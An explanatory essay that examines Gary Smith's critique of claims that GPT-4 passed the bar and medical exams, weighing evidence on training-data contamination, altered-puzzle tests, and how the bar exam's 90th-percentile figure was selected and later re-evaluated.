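# Gary Smith on claims that GPT-4 passed the bar and other professional exams

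## What was claimed about GPT-4 and professional exams, and what did Gary Smith say?

In March 2023, the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), which is a program that generates text. OpenAI also published the model's exam results, and the one that drew the most attention was for the bar exam, which US law graduates must pass before they can practise. A few months earlier, researchers had reported that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT came close to passing the American medical licensing exam. Some headlines described the software as equal to human professionals. Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College in California, has argued against that kind of inference for years. He thinks that LLMs reproduce patterns in text without knowing what the words mean, and that a fluent answer is no reason to trust them with important decisions.

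Developers train an LLM on an enormous quantity of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), adjusting the model until it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Smith's example, from a panel discussion published as Flux's *Artificial intelligence is going to change the world* (2023), is "I fell", after which "down" is a likely word. To answer a question, the model picks a likely token to follow it, adds that token to the text and repeats. It answers a multiple-choice bar exam question the same way, producing a letter and an explanation after the question and its options. In a later stage, called post-training, people mark the model's answers as good or bad and developers adjust it towards the good ones. Smith and his opponents agree on all of this, but disagree about what a system must have learned in order to predict so well.

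### The exam results

The first results were for ChatGPT before GPT-4. Kung and colleagues (2022) gave it the three exams of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and found that it performed "at or near the passing threshold" on each, with no special training. The news site Semafor kept a running list of such tests, *Here are all the academic exams ChatGPT has passed (and failed)* (2023), which reports a medical score of 60% on most of the exams, within the passing range. The list also includes a grade of B to B- on the final exam of a core MBA course at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, where the examiners praised its grasp of the basics but noted surprising mistakes in sixth-grade arithmetic. Law professors at the University of Minnesota found that ChatGPT would narrowly pass the finals of four courses, scoring below the average student. On a practice version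 of the multiple-choice bar exam, it scored 50.3% and failed, though it passed the sections on evidence and torts.

Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor at Illinois Tech, and Michael Bommarito had run that bar test. They also forecast that GPT-4 might pass "within the next 0-18 months", and it took about two months. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy recalled their forecast when the next result came out.

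In mid-March 2023 OpenAI published its report on GPT-4. Fast Company's *A look at ChatGPT's performance on the bar exam* quotes the report's widely repeated claim that the model's score on a simulated bar exam was "around the top 10% of test takers". The same week Katz, Bommarito and two co-authors posted *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. They had tested an early version of the model on the whole Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which many states use. The exam is 50% multiple-choice questions, 30% essays and 20% practical drafting tasks. The test was "zero-shot", meaning the prompts contained no worked examples. GPT-4 answered 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against a human average of 68%, and beat the human average in five of seven subjects. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* placed it in the 90th percentile, above about 90% of test-takers, while the previous model had been in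 the 10th. Other researchers later disputed the 90th-percentile figure. According to Attorney AI Tools' *Can ChatGPT Pass the Bar Exam?* (2026), the combined score was roughly 297 out of 400, enough to pass everywhere that uses the exam.

Microsoft researchers tested GPT-4 on medical questions in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), using two sets of official USMLE practice materials and a suite of medical question sets called MultiMedQA. They stressed that nobody had specialised GPT-4 for medicine. GPT-4 again did much better than the earlier model. Other groups have measured it at up to 86% on questions from Step 1, the first of the three USMLE exams, compared with about 63% for ChatGPT.

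News coverage made stronger claims than the researchers did. In January, MedPage Today ran the headline "AI passes U.S. Medical Licensing Exam". Cyprus Mail's *Bar exam score shows AI can keep up with 'human lawyers'* reported that AI could now outperform most law graduates on the test. Above the Law's *New GPT-4 Passes All Sections Of The Uniform Bar Exam* (2023) joked about "our future AI overlords" and suggested that the result might finally put an end to the bar exam.

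Kung and colleagues had suggested only that such models might help with medical education and, potentially, with clinical decisions. A week before the GPT-4 result, Katz insisted on a "human in the loop" in Illinois Tech's *ChatGPT can almost pass bar exam, but AI won't replace lawyers* (2023). He told Stephanie Wilkins, for *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*, that he did not "even really care about the bar exam, per se". He was interested instead that the model did some of the tasks lawyers do, and did them marginally better.

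CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics, and the legal technology company Casetext announced the bar result as "a watershed moment". Katz's co-author Pablo Arredondo, who belongs to both, said in an interview for Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* that the technology "is not a robot lawyer" and needs an attorney's oversight. He thought GPT-4 was the first model "smart enough" to power professional legal products. He had an interest in saying so, since he co-founded Casetext, which had such a product built on GPT-4. These researchers made the fairly limited claim that GPT-4 was a useful tool under supervision, and much of Smith's criticism is aimed at a stronger claim.

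### Smith's position

Smith, now an emeritus professor at Pomona College, came to AI from the stock market. He had been teaching investing for 50 years when he gave the interview in the college's *Generative AI*. Through that work he learned to distrust data mining, which means searching data for patterns that often turn out to be coincidences. Investors have "discovered", for example, that share prices depend on whether it snows in Boston on Christmas Eve. "AI is data mining on steroids," he said. He wrote *The AI Delusion* (2018) and *Distrust* (2023) out of the same suspicion.

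In *AI Is Still a Delusion* (2024), Smith gives an example of what worries him. A company's hiring software found that several good programmers in its database often visited a certain Japanese manga site, so it began counting visits to the site in an applicant's favour. The company's chief scientist admitted that the link was not causal but defended it as a strong correlation. She also boasted that the software kept changing its variables as correlations came and went. Smith argues that these changes show the correlations were not causal, because a causal relationship would have lasted.

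Most of Smith's essays on LLMs appear in Mind Matters, a publication of the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, where he is a senior fellow. The center describes its work as educating people about AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", so it has a stake in whether AI can match human intelligence. Smith's own argument does not depend on human exceptionalism. On the Flux panel, he said that a machine with general intelligence was possible "in principle", but not through predicting words.

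Smith has also praised LLMs. On the same panel he called ChatGPT "absolutely astonishing". In June 2023, in *The LLM Deep Fake*, he wrote that LLMs had become far more impressive within months. In February 2026, after a reader sent him a critique by the newer model GPT-5.2 of one of his essays, he called it "impressive", as the computer scientist George Montañez recounts in Mind Matters' *Of Logic and Lawyers* (2026).

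Smith's complaint is that this fluency comes without any understanding of meaning. In *An AI that can "write" is feeding delusions* (Salon, January 2023), he asked GPT-3, an earlier model, how many pennies would be in each group if someone had 47, threw away 44 and divided the rest into three groups. GPT-3 answered three, but the correct answer is one. Asked whether it was sure, it gave a confident explanation that began by dividing 44 by 3 and got that wrong too. Smith wrote that training on more text may make the output more convincing without giving the model any way to tell true from false.

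The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton takes the opposite view. He argues that a system has to understand what people are saying to predict the next word really well, so training it to predict forces it to understand. Smith calls this circular. It is better described as an empirical bet that no simpler method would predict as well. The bad answers Smith cites are evidence against that bet for the model that gave them, but they can't show what a later model has or hasn't learned.

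On the Flux panel, Jeff Schatten, a business professor at Washington and Lee University, asked Smith at what point it would stop mattering that the system understands nothing, if its errors became rare. Smith replied that he preferred the word "competence" to "intelligence", and asked whether anyone would trust a text generator to choose among a hundred job applicants or set a prison sentence. Schatten said that algorithms already beat judges at decisions such as bail and parole. Smith thought the evidence showed "exactly the opposite". He said the algorithms he knew of did no better than a person's age, gender and number of arrests, and were biased against Black people. The exchange settles little, because Schatten was relying on a book by Malcolm Gladwell, Smith named no study, and the algorithms they discussed were not LLMs.

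Competence is nonetheless the most useful idea in Smith's writing for judging an exam result. In February 2023, in *Let's Take the "I" Out of AI*, he set aside the debate over what intelligence is and asked whether computers can be trusted with specific tasks. He wrote that the answer will be "sometimes" yes and "often no", and that conversations with text generators will never settle it. Taken strictly, that would rule out nearly any written exam as evidence, but Smith had proposed one himself the year before. In his "Smith test", from *Turing Tests Are Terribly Misleading*, a computer gets a list of statistical correlations and has to label each one meaningful or coincidental. He suggested that once computers do as well as people, we might consider them competent enough to make reliable recommendations. So he accepts some tests, provided they measure the ability that the job requires.

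Smith's criticism rests on a warning he has repeated, with small changes, since *The AI Delusion*: the real danger is that we *think* computers are smarter than us, and so trust them with decisions they should not be making. He usually has hiring, loans, insurance prices and prison sentences in mind. A headline about a chatbot passing the bar could feed such trust, though Smith did not make that connection himself in 2023.

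### What he said about exams

No essay, talk or book passage from 2023 or 2024 has surfaced in which Smith discusses GPT-4's bar result or the USMLE results by name. The record may be incomplete, since he also gave long interviews, including an 82-minute one on ChatGPT and other subjects for Far Out with Faust's *How Intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2023). Readers can apply his general arguments about meaning, correlation and misplaced trust to the bar exam. He did write directly, and early, about his own exams.

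In October 2022, Smith gave GPT-3 two questions from a midterm in his introductory statistics class, and it failed both. Smith (2022) wrote that AI excels at "rote memorization and BS essays" and hoped it might push teachers to test critical thinking instead. He returned to the subject in *Text Generators, Education, and Critical Thinking* in March 2023, the month of the GPT-4 report. ChatGPT now got both questions right, but Smith could not tell why. He posts his questions and answers online, so the model might have been trained on them, or the people fine-tuning it might have responded to his earlier session.

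He therefore turned to his final exam, which his students had taken after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT got some questions right and others wrong. One question described a study of 204 couples, of whom 167 were still married and 37 had divorced. A statistical model had correctly predicted 123 of the marriages and 17 of the divorces. Students had to find the probability that a couple predicted to divorce really did. The model had predicted divorce for 61 couples (the 17, plus 44 who stayed married), so the answer is 17/61, or 28%. ChatGPT answered 46%, which is 17/37, the probability that a couple who divorced had been predicted to. Many people make this mistake, but Smith thought the question was straightforward.

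ChatGPT also missed a multiple-choice question that every student in the class answered correctly. Another question asked about the claim that, because 90 of 100 job applications fail, each rejection makes a later offer more likely. Every student recognised the fallacy. ChatGPT wrote 248 words without identifying it and ended with encouragement to learn from each rejection.

ChatGPT did fail questions that the students found easy. But Smith picked only a handful of questions, gave no overall score, and tested the older model, ChatGPT, which had also failed the bar practice test. His results are consistent with the researchers' finding about ChatGPT and are not evidence against their finding about GPT-4.

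A year later, Smith was still testing ChatGPT 3.5, which predates GPT-4, along with two newer rivals, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. In *When It Comes to Critical Thinking, AI Flunks the Test*, Smith and Funk (2024) gave all three a question based on one of Smith's exams. The programs had to write a report with recommendations based on a study that found that children in neighbourhoods with more library books get better test scores. Students see that richer families may live in those neighbourhoods. None of the programs raised this point, and Copilot's answer strayed into childhood obesity.

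The essay also describes how Smith checks whether an exam question calls for critical thinking. He tries it on LLMs, and if they fail, he concludes that it probably does. This may be a useful way to set an exam, but it provides almost no evidence that LLMs can't think critically, because any question they answer correctly is not counted as calling for critical thinking.

Others, including Webb, a researcher quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, suspected that GPT-4 had seen old professional exams. Smith had raised that possibility only for his own questions. In a January 2025 podcast, *The Hype and Limitations of Generative AI*, he compared LLMs to a student who reads hundreds of physics textbooks and can recite every formula without understanding physics. In May 2025, in *Yes, Large Language Models May Soon be Smarter than Humans…*, he granted that LLMs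 are "reasonably competent at retrieving facts" and admitted he had been naive to hope that teachers would give up multiple-choice tests.

Smith first mentions a law exam by name in February 2026, in *AI-Lawyers Will Have Fools for Clients*, one of several pieces in which he doubts that LLMs can replace lawyers. He cites Clay Shirky of New York University on the confusion between passing the LSAT and being a good lawyer. A lawyer had told Shirky how little of his day was like answering an LSAT question. The LSAT is the law school entrance test, which applicants take years before the bar exam.

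## Did the models work out the answers or recall them?

Smith also tests LLMs by changing details in famous puzzles, which bears more directly on the exam results. The web holds many copies of these puzzles and their solutions, so an LLM can get one right by repeating text from its training data. When a detail changes, the familiar solution may no longer fit, and a model that can't reason should go wrong. Smith concludes from tests like this that models memorise answers, fail when a problem changes, and understand nothing of what they write, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

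### Changing the puzzle

In *ChatGPT and its ilk are still "fake" intelligence* (Salon, April 2023), Smith tried a variant of the Bertrand's box puzzle. A box holds three cards. One is red on both sides, one is blue on both sides, and the third is red on one side and green on the other. You pick a card at random, look at a random side and see red. What is the probability that the other side is green? The answer is 1/3, because you could be looking at any of three red sides, all equally likely, and only one of them has green on the back. It is easy to answer 1/2 by mistake, by ruling out the blue card and counting the two cards left.

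ChatGPT took nine steps to reach an answer of 0. It treated the red-green card as twice as likely as the all-red card to show a red side, which is backwards. Then it applied Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and used a zero where it needed a one. Its response ended with the claim that the two cards were equally likely, which contradicts its answer. Smith asked three more times in June, for *The LLM Deep Fake*, and got 1, 2/3 and 1/2.

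These are bad answers, but they don't look much like memorised ones. Smith had only changed a blue side to green, which doesn't affect the mathematics. The probability of blue on the back is also 1/3 in the usual version, so a model that repeated the textbook solution would have been right, and ChatGPT failed at recall as well as reasoning. Smith doesn't report in either essay how ChatGPT answered the original puzzle, so we can't compare its answers to the two versions.

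The Monty Hall problem makes a better test because altering it changes the answer. A prize is behind one of three doors. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different door with no prize behind it and offers to let you switch. Your door had a 1/3 chance of hiding the prize. The host can always find a losing door to open, so opening one doesn't change that chance, and the other closed door must have the remaining 2/3.

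The same reasoning works for any larger number of doors, n. Your door keeps its chance of 1/n, and the other doors have (n − 1)/n between them. After the host opens one of those, the n − 2 still closed share that chance equally, so switching to one of them wins with probability (n − 1)/(n(n − 2)), which is 3/8 for four doors and 9/80 for ten.

Smith gave ChatGPT the three-door and ten-door versions in *Let's Take the "I" Out of AI*. He gave Google's chatbot Bard a four-door version in *Large Language Models are Still Smoke and Mirrors*. In January 2025 he gave a two-door version to o1, a newer OpenAI model designed to work through a problem before answering, and described the result in *AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent*.

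| Doors | Chance of winning if you stay | Chance if you switch | The model's answer for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 (ChatGPT, February 2023) |
| 10 | 1/10 | 9/80 | 1/8, 71.1% and 87.5% on three tries (ChatGPT, February 2023) |
| 4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 2/3 (Bard, December 2023) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 (o1, January 2025) |

The ten-door answers look like confusion. On one try, ChatGPT advised Smith not to switch, on the false grounds that 1/8 is lower than 1/10. The four-door and two-door answers look much more like recall. Bard correctly gave the chosen door a 1/4 chance, but then treated the problem as if only one other door were still closed and arrived at the answer to the three-door puzzle. In the two-door version, the host shows you a goat behind the only door you could switch to, so there is no real puzzle. But o1 called it "the classic Monty Hall Problem" and reasoned about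 a third door that Smith never mentioned.

So even in 2025, a leading model could answer a changed puzzle as if it were the familiar version. Smith usually reports a single conversation, so his examples don't show how often this happened. In August 2025, he proposed a game of tic-tac-toe to GPT-5 in which the grid is rotated 90 degrees before the start. The rotation changes nothing, but Futurism reported that the model became "increasingly befuddled". When another user tried the same thing, GPT-5 replied that an empty board looks exactly the same after the rotation, although it still had trouble with other versions of the game.

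Other researchers have used Smith's method. MIT Technology Review describes a test in which a character called Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3 correctly predicted that Sam would expect chocolate, and the Stanford researcher Michal Kosinski took this as a sign that it could track other people's beliefs. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, then changed the story so that the bag was transparent, and GPT-3 got Sam's beliefs wrong.

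The same article also reports evidence against recall. Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote number-pattern puzzles from scratch so that they couldn't be in any training data. He and his colleagues gave GPT-3 several tests of analogy, and it beat a group of undergraduates on some of them. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, praised the study but pointed out that turning pictures into numbers had made the puzzles easier for the program. Even so, it is hard to see how GPT-3 could have solved the puzzles by recall alone.

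### Had GPT-4 seen the exam questions?

Training-data contamination occurs when the text a model learned from includes test questions or answers, or close copies of them. A high score may then reflect memory. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection to OpenAI's exam results in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, soon after GPT-4 came out.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence came from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, had found that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor tested it on problems from different times in 2021, and found that it could regularly solve easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. When they gave it just the title of a problem,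 it produced a link to the contest the problem came from. It had no internet access, so it must have memorised the link.

Twenty problems is a small sample, and the recent ones might have been harder. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues ran a much larger study, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, using problems from Codeforces and from Project Euler, a site with mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. They counted how often each problem appeared on GitHub, where programmers share their work. GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared more often, but only when the problems were from before the cutoff. The mix of topics and difficulty did not change noticeably after the cutoff. GPT-4 solved none of the 73 Project Euler problems from after the cutoff.

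That is strong evidence of memorisation. But on the newer Codeforces problems, GPT-4 still did better on easy ones than on hard ones, as human programmers do. Roberts and colleagues took this to mean that contamination did not fully explain its performance.

OpenAI had checked the professional exams for contamination. It stripped the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters, and searched for them in the training data. If any string turned up, the question counted as contaminated, and OpenAI recalculated the score without it. Narayanan and Kapoor called this method "superficial and sloppy", because it would miss a question that had appeared with different names and numbers. They suggested measuring how similar two questions are instead of looking for exact matches.

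The check flagged 39% of the multiple-choice questions on the LSAT. GPT-4 got 64% of those right and 84% of the others. If memorised answers had raised its score, you would expect it to do better on the flagged questions. But the check searched only for the text of the questions, so the answers may never have been in the training data.

OpenAI found no matches for the bar exam, but its check is too weak for that alone to be very reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that OpenAI had used publicly available exams for most of its tests and that the bar exam was the exception. They inferred that the bar exam was a fresh one because collaborators from Casetext and CodeX had helped with it. Contamination is therefore a weak objection to the bar exam result, which got the most attention.

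As a precaution, Microsoft's researchers used medical exam questions from behind a paywall, but MIT Technology Review objected that GPT-4 could still have seen similar ones. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is another reason to doubt that leaked questions explain the result. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, GPT-4 got 83% to 85% on the official self-assessments for the first two steps of the USMLE, with no worked examples in the prompt, while GPT-3.5 got about 50%. Both models' training data ended in September 2021, so a leak before then could have helped either of them. GPT-4 may just have been better at memorising, but a gap that big suggests it had improved in other ways too.

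Narayanan and Kapoor argued that testing a model on new questions doesn't fully rule out memorisation, because memorisation comes in degrees. A model that has never seen a particular question has probably seen many like it, and can answer it with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. They cited an MBA exam question that Mitchell had altered slightly, in ways that wouldn't fool a person but did fool ChatGPT. A reader replied under their article that GPT-4 had answered the altered question correctly every time.

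### Two economics exams

Two economics professors came close to running the experiment that this argument calls for, and got opposite results.

Bryan Caplan of George Mason University gave ChatGPT his labour economics midterm, and it got a D. He then made a public bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that his first thought was that his blog post about the exam had got into the training data, though friends assured him it hadn't.

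To make sure, Caplan gave GPT-4 the midterm for a completely new course, which had no earlier exams. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. One question was how large a population must be before government action in a pandemic does more harm than good, if the action saves 800,000 years of life but makes everyone's life 1% worse for a year. GPT-4 set 1% of the population equal to 800,000, got 80 million, and received full marks. Recall could have helped with some of the other questions, which were about Caplan's own published opinions, such as one on his essay about unpaid internships.

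Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester took his questions from recent final exams in a second-year course. ChatGPT scored zero out of 90 and GPT-4 scored four, he reports in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. In one question, 100 identical people queue every day for raspberries, and the government starts giving them free coffee. Each cup costs $1, but the people in the queue value it at only 75 cents. GPT-4 subtracted $75 from $100 and answered that this costs society $25. But free coffee makes queueing more attractive, so the queue grows until the extra waiting cancels out the value of the coffee. Nobody is better off, and society loses the full $100.

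Part of the difference between the two results comes from the marking. Caplan gave plenty of partial credit, while Landsburg gave none for steps that students should have known before the course. Landsburg also left a condition out of one question and made an arithmetic mistake in his own solution to it. More generous marking would have raised GPT-4's score, but probably not to a pass. Its answer to the question with the missing condition wrongly had a monopoly maximising its profit by setting its price equal to marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), as happens under competition.

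The bigger difference is in the questions. Each of Landsburg's looks like a textbook exercise but has a twist that makes the usual answer wrong. One of his readers commented that GPT-4 sounded like an economist and fell through every "logical trapdoor". In effect, Landsburg had set an exam of altered problems, and GPT-4 did as badly on it as Smith would have predicted. On Caplan's exam, though, it applied familiar ideas to questions it had never seen. Most bar exam questions require candidates to apply an established rule to new facts, which seems closer to Caplan's exam, although bar examiners set traps too.

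### Can LLMs reason logically?

In November 2023, Smith wrote in *LLMs Are Still Faux Intelligence* that LLMs are "incapable of logical reasoning" and that changing a well-known problem slightly is a very simple way to demonstrate it. He had predicted in June that OpenAI would eventually "tweak" ChatGPT to solve the card problem, but that new questions would still expose its "immutable inadequacies".

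Smith risks explaining away every result. If a wrong answer proves that a model can't reason, and a right answer proves only that someone has tweaked it, no answer can count against him. His own appeal to new questions avoids this problem, because researchers can test a model on questions that nobody has had a chance to tweak it for.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 new questions in groups of four close variants. The questions are easy for people, but the exam is harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be, because at least one of five AI models had to get each group's starting question wrong at least once in four tries. The best five of the 18 models tested still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants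 in a group.

A system that could only repeat known solutions would not do this well on newly written questions. But the drop to 86% supports Smith's method, since a single correct answer is weak evidence that the model will get a near-identical question right. These are variants of new questions rather than famous ones, so they don't directly test for the mistake o1 made.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with images than with text. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, published in July 2026, the best of six models solved only 9 of 85 visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops, while three people averaged 96%. These visual failures are weak evidence of how models would do on an exam that consists mostly of text.

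The clearest evidence against Smith comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, which had no existing proof to recall. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

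A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checking programs accept it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors or hidden assumptions.

Smith worries that people mistake fluent text for sound reasoning, but a proof checker avoids that problem because it accepts only valid steps. Alpöge also worked on the proof, which, like most mathematics, builds on published results. But nobody could have tweaked Claude to give a known answer, because no one had solved the problem before. Smith was wrong that LLMs in general can't reason logically and that the fault was permanent. His evidence about the chatbots of 2023 is still valid, and we can't infer from a 2026 proof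 how much GPT-4 reasoned when it took the bar exam.

Smith could accept all this and still hold that LLMs understand nothing, because a formal proof doesn't require knowing how words relate to the world. But his altered puzzles don't establish that claim, since a student who has memorised some answers and falls for trick questions may still understand a good deal of the subject. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell makes the more modest claim that AI doesn't think or reason as humans do, which could be true even of a system that reasons very well.

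## Were the results selected to impress?

Even if GPT-4 worked out its answers, the public may have got too favorable an impression of them. Smith thinks people who believe in LLMs notice the evidence that suits them and explain away the rest, and that companies profit from encouraging them. He doesn't discuss the bar result in the essays where he makes this charge, but the result is a good test of it.

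Smith's main comparison, in Mind Matters' *The Large Language Model (LLM) “Superpower” Illusion Dies Hard*, is with J. B. Rhine, who ran millions of tests of extra-sensory perception (ESP) from the 1930s onwards. Rhine's subjects tried to name hidden cards, each with one of five symbols. When someone did unusually badly, Rhine counted that as evidence of ESP too, reasoning that the subject was deliberately giving wrong answers to embarrass him. If the guesses didn't match the cards, he checked whether they matched the next card or the one after that. Each extra way to score a hit makes it more likely that one will occur by chance.

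Smith has little evidence that LLM enthusiasts do the same. He quotes two readers who disagreed with him, but neither presented a failure as a success. One brought up self-driving cars and the Go program AlphaGo, which, as Smith points out, aren't LLMs. The other thought that "good enough" AI could still matter a great deal.

In *Retroactively Validated Hype*, Andrew Gelman, a statistician who often discusses Smith's examples on his blog, describes a company claiming that its AI can do something it can't do yet but can a year later. He contrasts this with hype about things that never worked at all, such as the Bible code. ESP belongs in that group, unlike LLMs. However, a claim that comes true a year later was still false when the company made it.

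Smith's better example is a promotional video for Google's Gemini model from December 2023. In Mind Matters, he recounted how Chris Anderson, who organises the TED conferences, saw the video and wondered whether the next Gemini could soon contribute intelligently to a board meeting. Software engineer Grady Booch replied that the demo was "incredibly edited" and that Anderson had been deceived. Viewers can't count the failures behind an edited video, whereas an exam has a fixed set of questions and a pass mark.

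In June 2023, also for Mind Matters, Smith gave three "follow the money" reasons why people overrate AI. He argued that social media companies want regulators to worry about superintelligence instead of disinformation, and that companies using unreliable algorithms for hiring or loans benefit from the same distraction. His third reason, which bears on exam scores, was that AI companies raise more money and sell more products if AI seems powerful. Casetext, which sold a legal product built on GPT-4, employed two of the bar exam study's four authors. That is a good reason to check the result, but it doesn't show whether the result was wrong.

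### Where the 90th percentile came from

Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree, checked GPT-4's reported bar exam percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He began by noting that the organisation that writes the UBE doesn't publish percentiles. OpenAI gave sources for its other percentiles but none for this one. In the bar study, the figure appeared only in a footnote, which referred to a chart "from a recent exam administration".

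The chart that fits best is from the Illinois bar exam of February 2019, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the bar in February do so because they failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, there were 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers. In February 2023, 35% of repeat takers there passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. So GPT-4's 90th percentile ranking probably came from comparing it with a group in which most people had already failed the exam.

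Martínez kept GPT-4's score at the 298 out of 400 that OpenAI reported, and changed the comparison group:

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July takers | about 68th | about 86th | about 48th |
| First-time takers | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | about 69th | about 15th |

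The July row comes from another Illinois chart. No chart exists for first-time takers, so Martínez assumed that their scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. They average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the written half to match, so their average total is 287.6. He used New York's pass rate to calculate the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. It equals (x − μ)/z, where x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is how many standard deviations the pass mark must be from the average to give that pass rate. GPT-4's 298 is about 10 points above the average, which is about the 62nd percentile.

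Among 100 of these first-time candidates, about 62 scored below GPT-4, and on this curve roughly 30 of those missed 270, the most common pass mark. Without the 30 who failed, GPT-4 is ahead of 32 out of 70, or about 46%. (Martínez gives 48% in his abstract and 45% in his results.) GPT-4's percentile falls, even though its score is the same, because the comparison no longer includes the lowest-scoring candidates.

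GPT-4 did worse on the written half of the exam, scoring 140 out of 200 on the essays and drafting tasks compared with 158 on multiple choice. The written score is below the average for first-time test takers. Martínez's estimate of the 15th percentile is probably a little too low, because he assumed that everyone with a written score under 135 failed and removed them. Some of them would have passed thanks to a good multiple-choice score, and he admits that the assumption is unrealistic.

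The 140 is also uncertain because Katz and his co-authors marked the written answers themselves. They compared them with good answers published by state bars, whereas real examiners have detailed marking guidelines and special training. They also gave GPT-4 each essay question in parts, because they had found that this produced more detailed answers. They say they marked conservatively and that colleagues who looked at samples gave the same marks or higher. Martínez calculates that a written score nine points lower would move GPT-4 from the 48th percentile of July takers on that half of the exam to the 31st.

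Even the lower percentiles may overstate GPT-4's performance, because bar candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark. Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, reports that Martínez compared this to a military fitness test in a talk to New York lawyers. If you need to run a seven-minute mile to pass, you might not train to run a faster one.

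### Did GPT-4 still pass?

The results were selected to impress. Katz and his co-authors gave GPT-4 a total of 297, and pass marks in the states that use the Uniform Bar Exam range from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona. GPT-4 would have failed in Arizona only if they had marked the written half about 25 points too high. Martínez accepts that only wildly inaccurate marking could overturn the pass.

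He also repeated the multiple-choice half, and GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, against the original 75.7%. It scored 70.9% with a bare prompt and 79.5% with a prompt that included worked examples. The published figure is between the two, so the researchers hadn't picked the setup that scored highest. They put all of GPT-4's written answers online, where anyone can mark them again.

OpenAI was fairly open about the other exams. The results table in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has 34 rows, including some poor scores. GPT-4 got 2 out of 5 in Advanced Placement (AP) English Literature, an exam for high school students, which put it between the 8th and 22nd percentile. It solved 3 of 45 hard programming problems from the site Leetcode, and its Codeforces rating was below the 5th percentile. For the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI ran itself, it generally settled its method on a practice exam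 and then ran the real one only once, so it couldn't repeat the exam to get a better score. A day after the launch, Capelouto (2023) reported in Semafor's *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* that GPT-4 "didn't do great" on writing.

OpenAI disclosed its bad results but chose which result to advertise. The report's abstract names a single exam, the bar, where GPT-4 had apparently jumped from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Martínez found that jump suspicious because the rise on the LSAT was only about half as big, and GPT-4 had not improved on GPT-3.5 at all on three exams that test writing, which is half of the bar exam. The most striking of 34 results is more likely than the others to contain an error in its favour. Smith has warned investors about much the same problem for decades.

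The publicity claimed more than OpenAI did. Illinois Tech, Katz's university, said in a press release that the result proved AI can perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". The study measured answers to exam questions, and on the written ones GPT-4 was probably worse than most people who pass.

AI companies have continued to choose flattering comparisons. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the AI safety researcher Chan describes how OpenAI announced a score of 88.7% for its later model GPT-4o on a widely used test of academic knowledge. OpenAI had told GPT-4o to reason step by step, but compared its score with those of models that hadn't been given that help. Under the same conditions as the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Chan advises readers to distrust headline claims but says that specific claims about test scores are "almost always correct". The bar result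 fits this rule well, since GPT-4's reported score was accurate but its reported percentile wasn't.

### Smith's own tests

Smith's evidence needs the same scrutiny. In March 2024, Smith and Funk published an essay in the Chronicle of Higher Education about three questions they had asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini. One was the question about library books and test scores. They write that they changed the wording "slightly" from Smith's exam, in case the models had been trained on the original.

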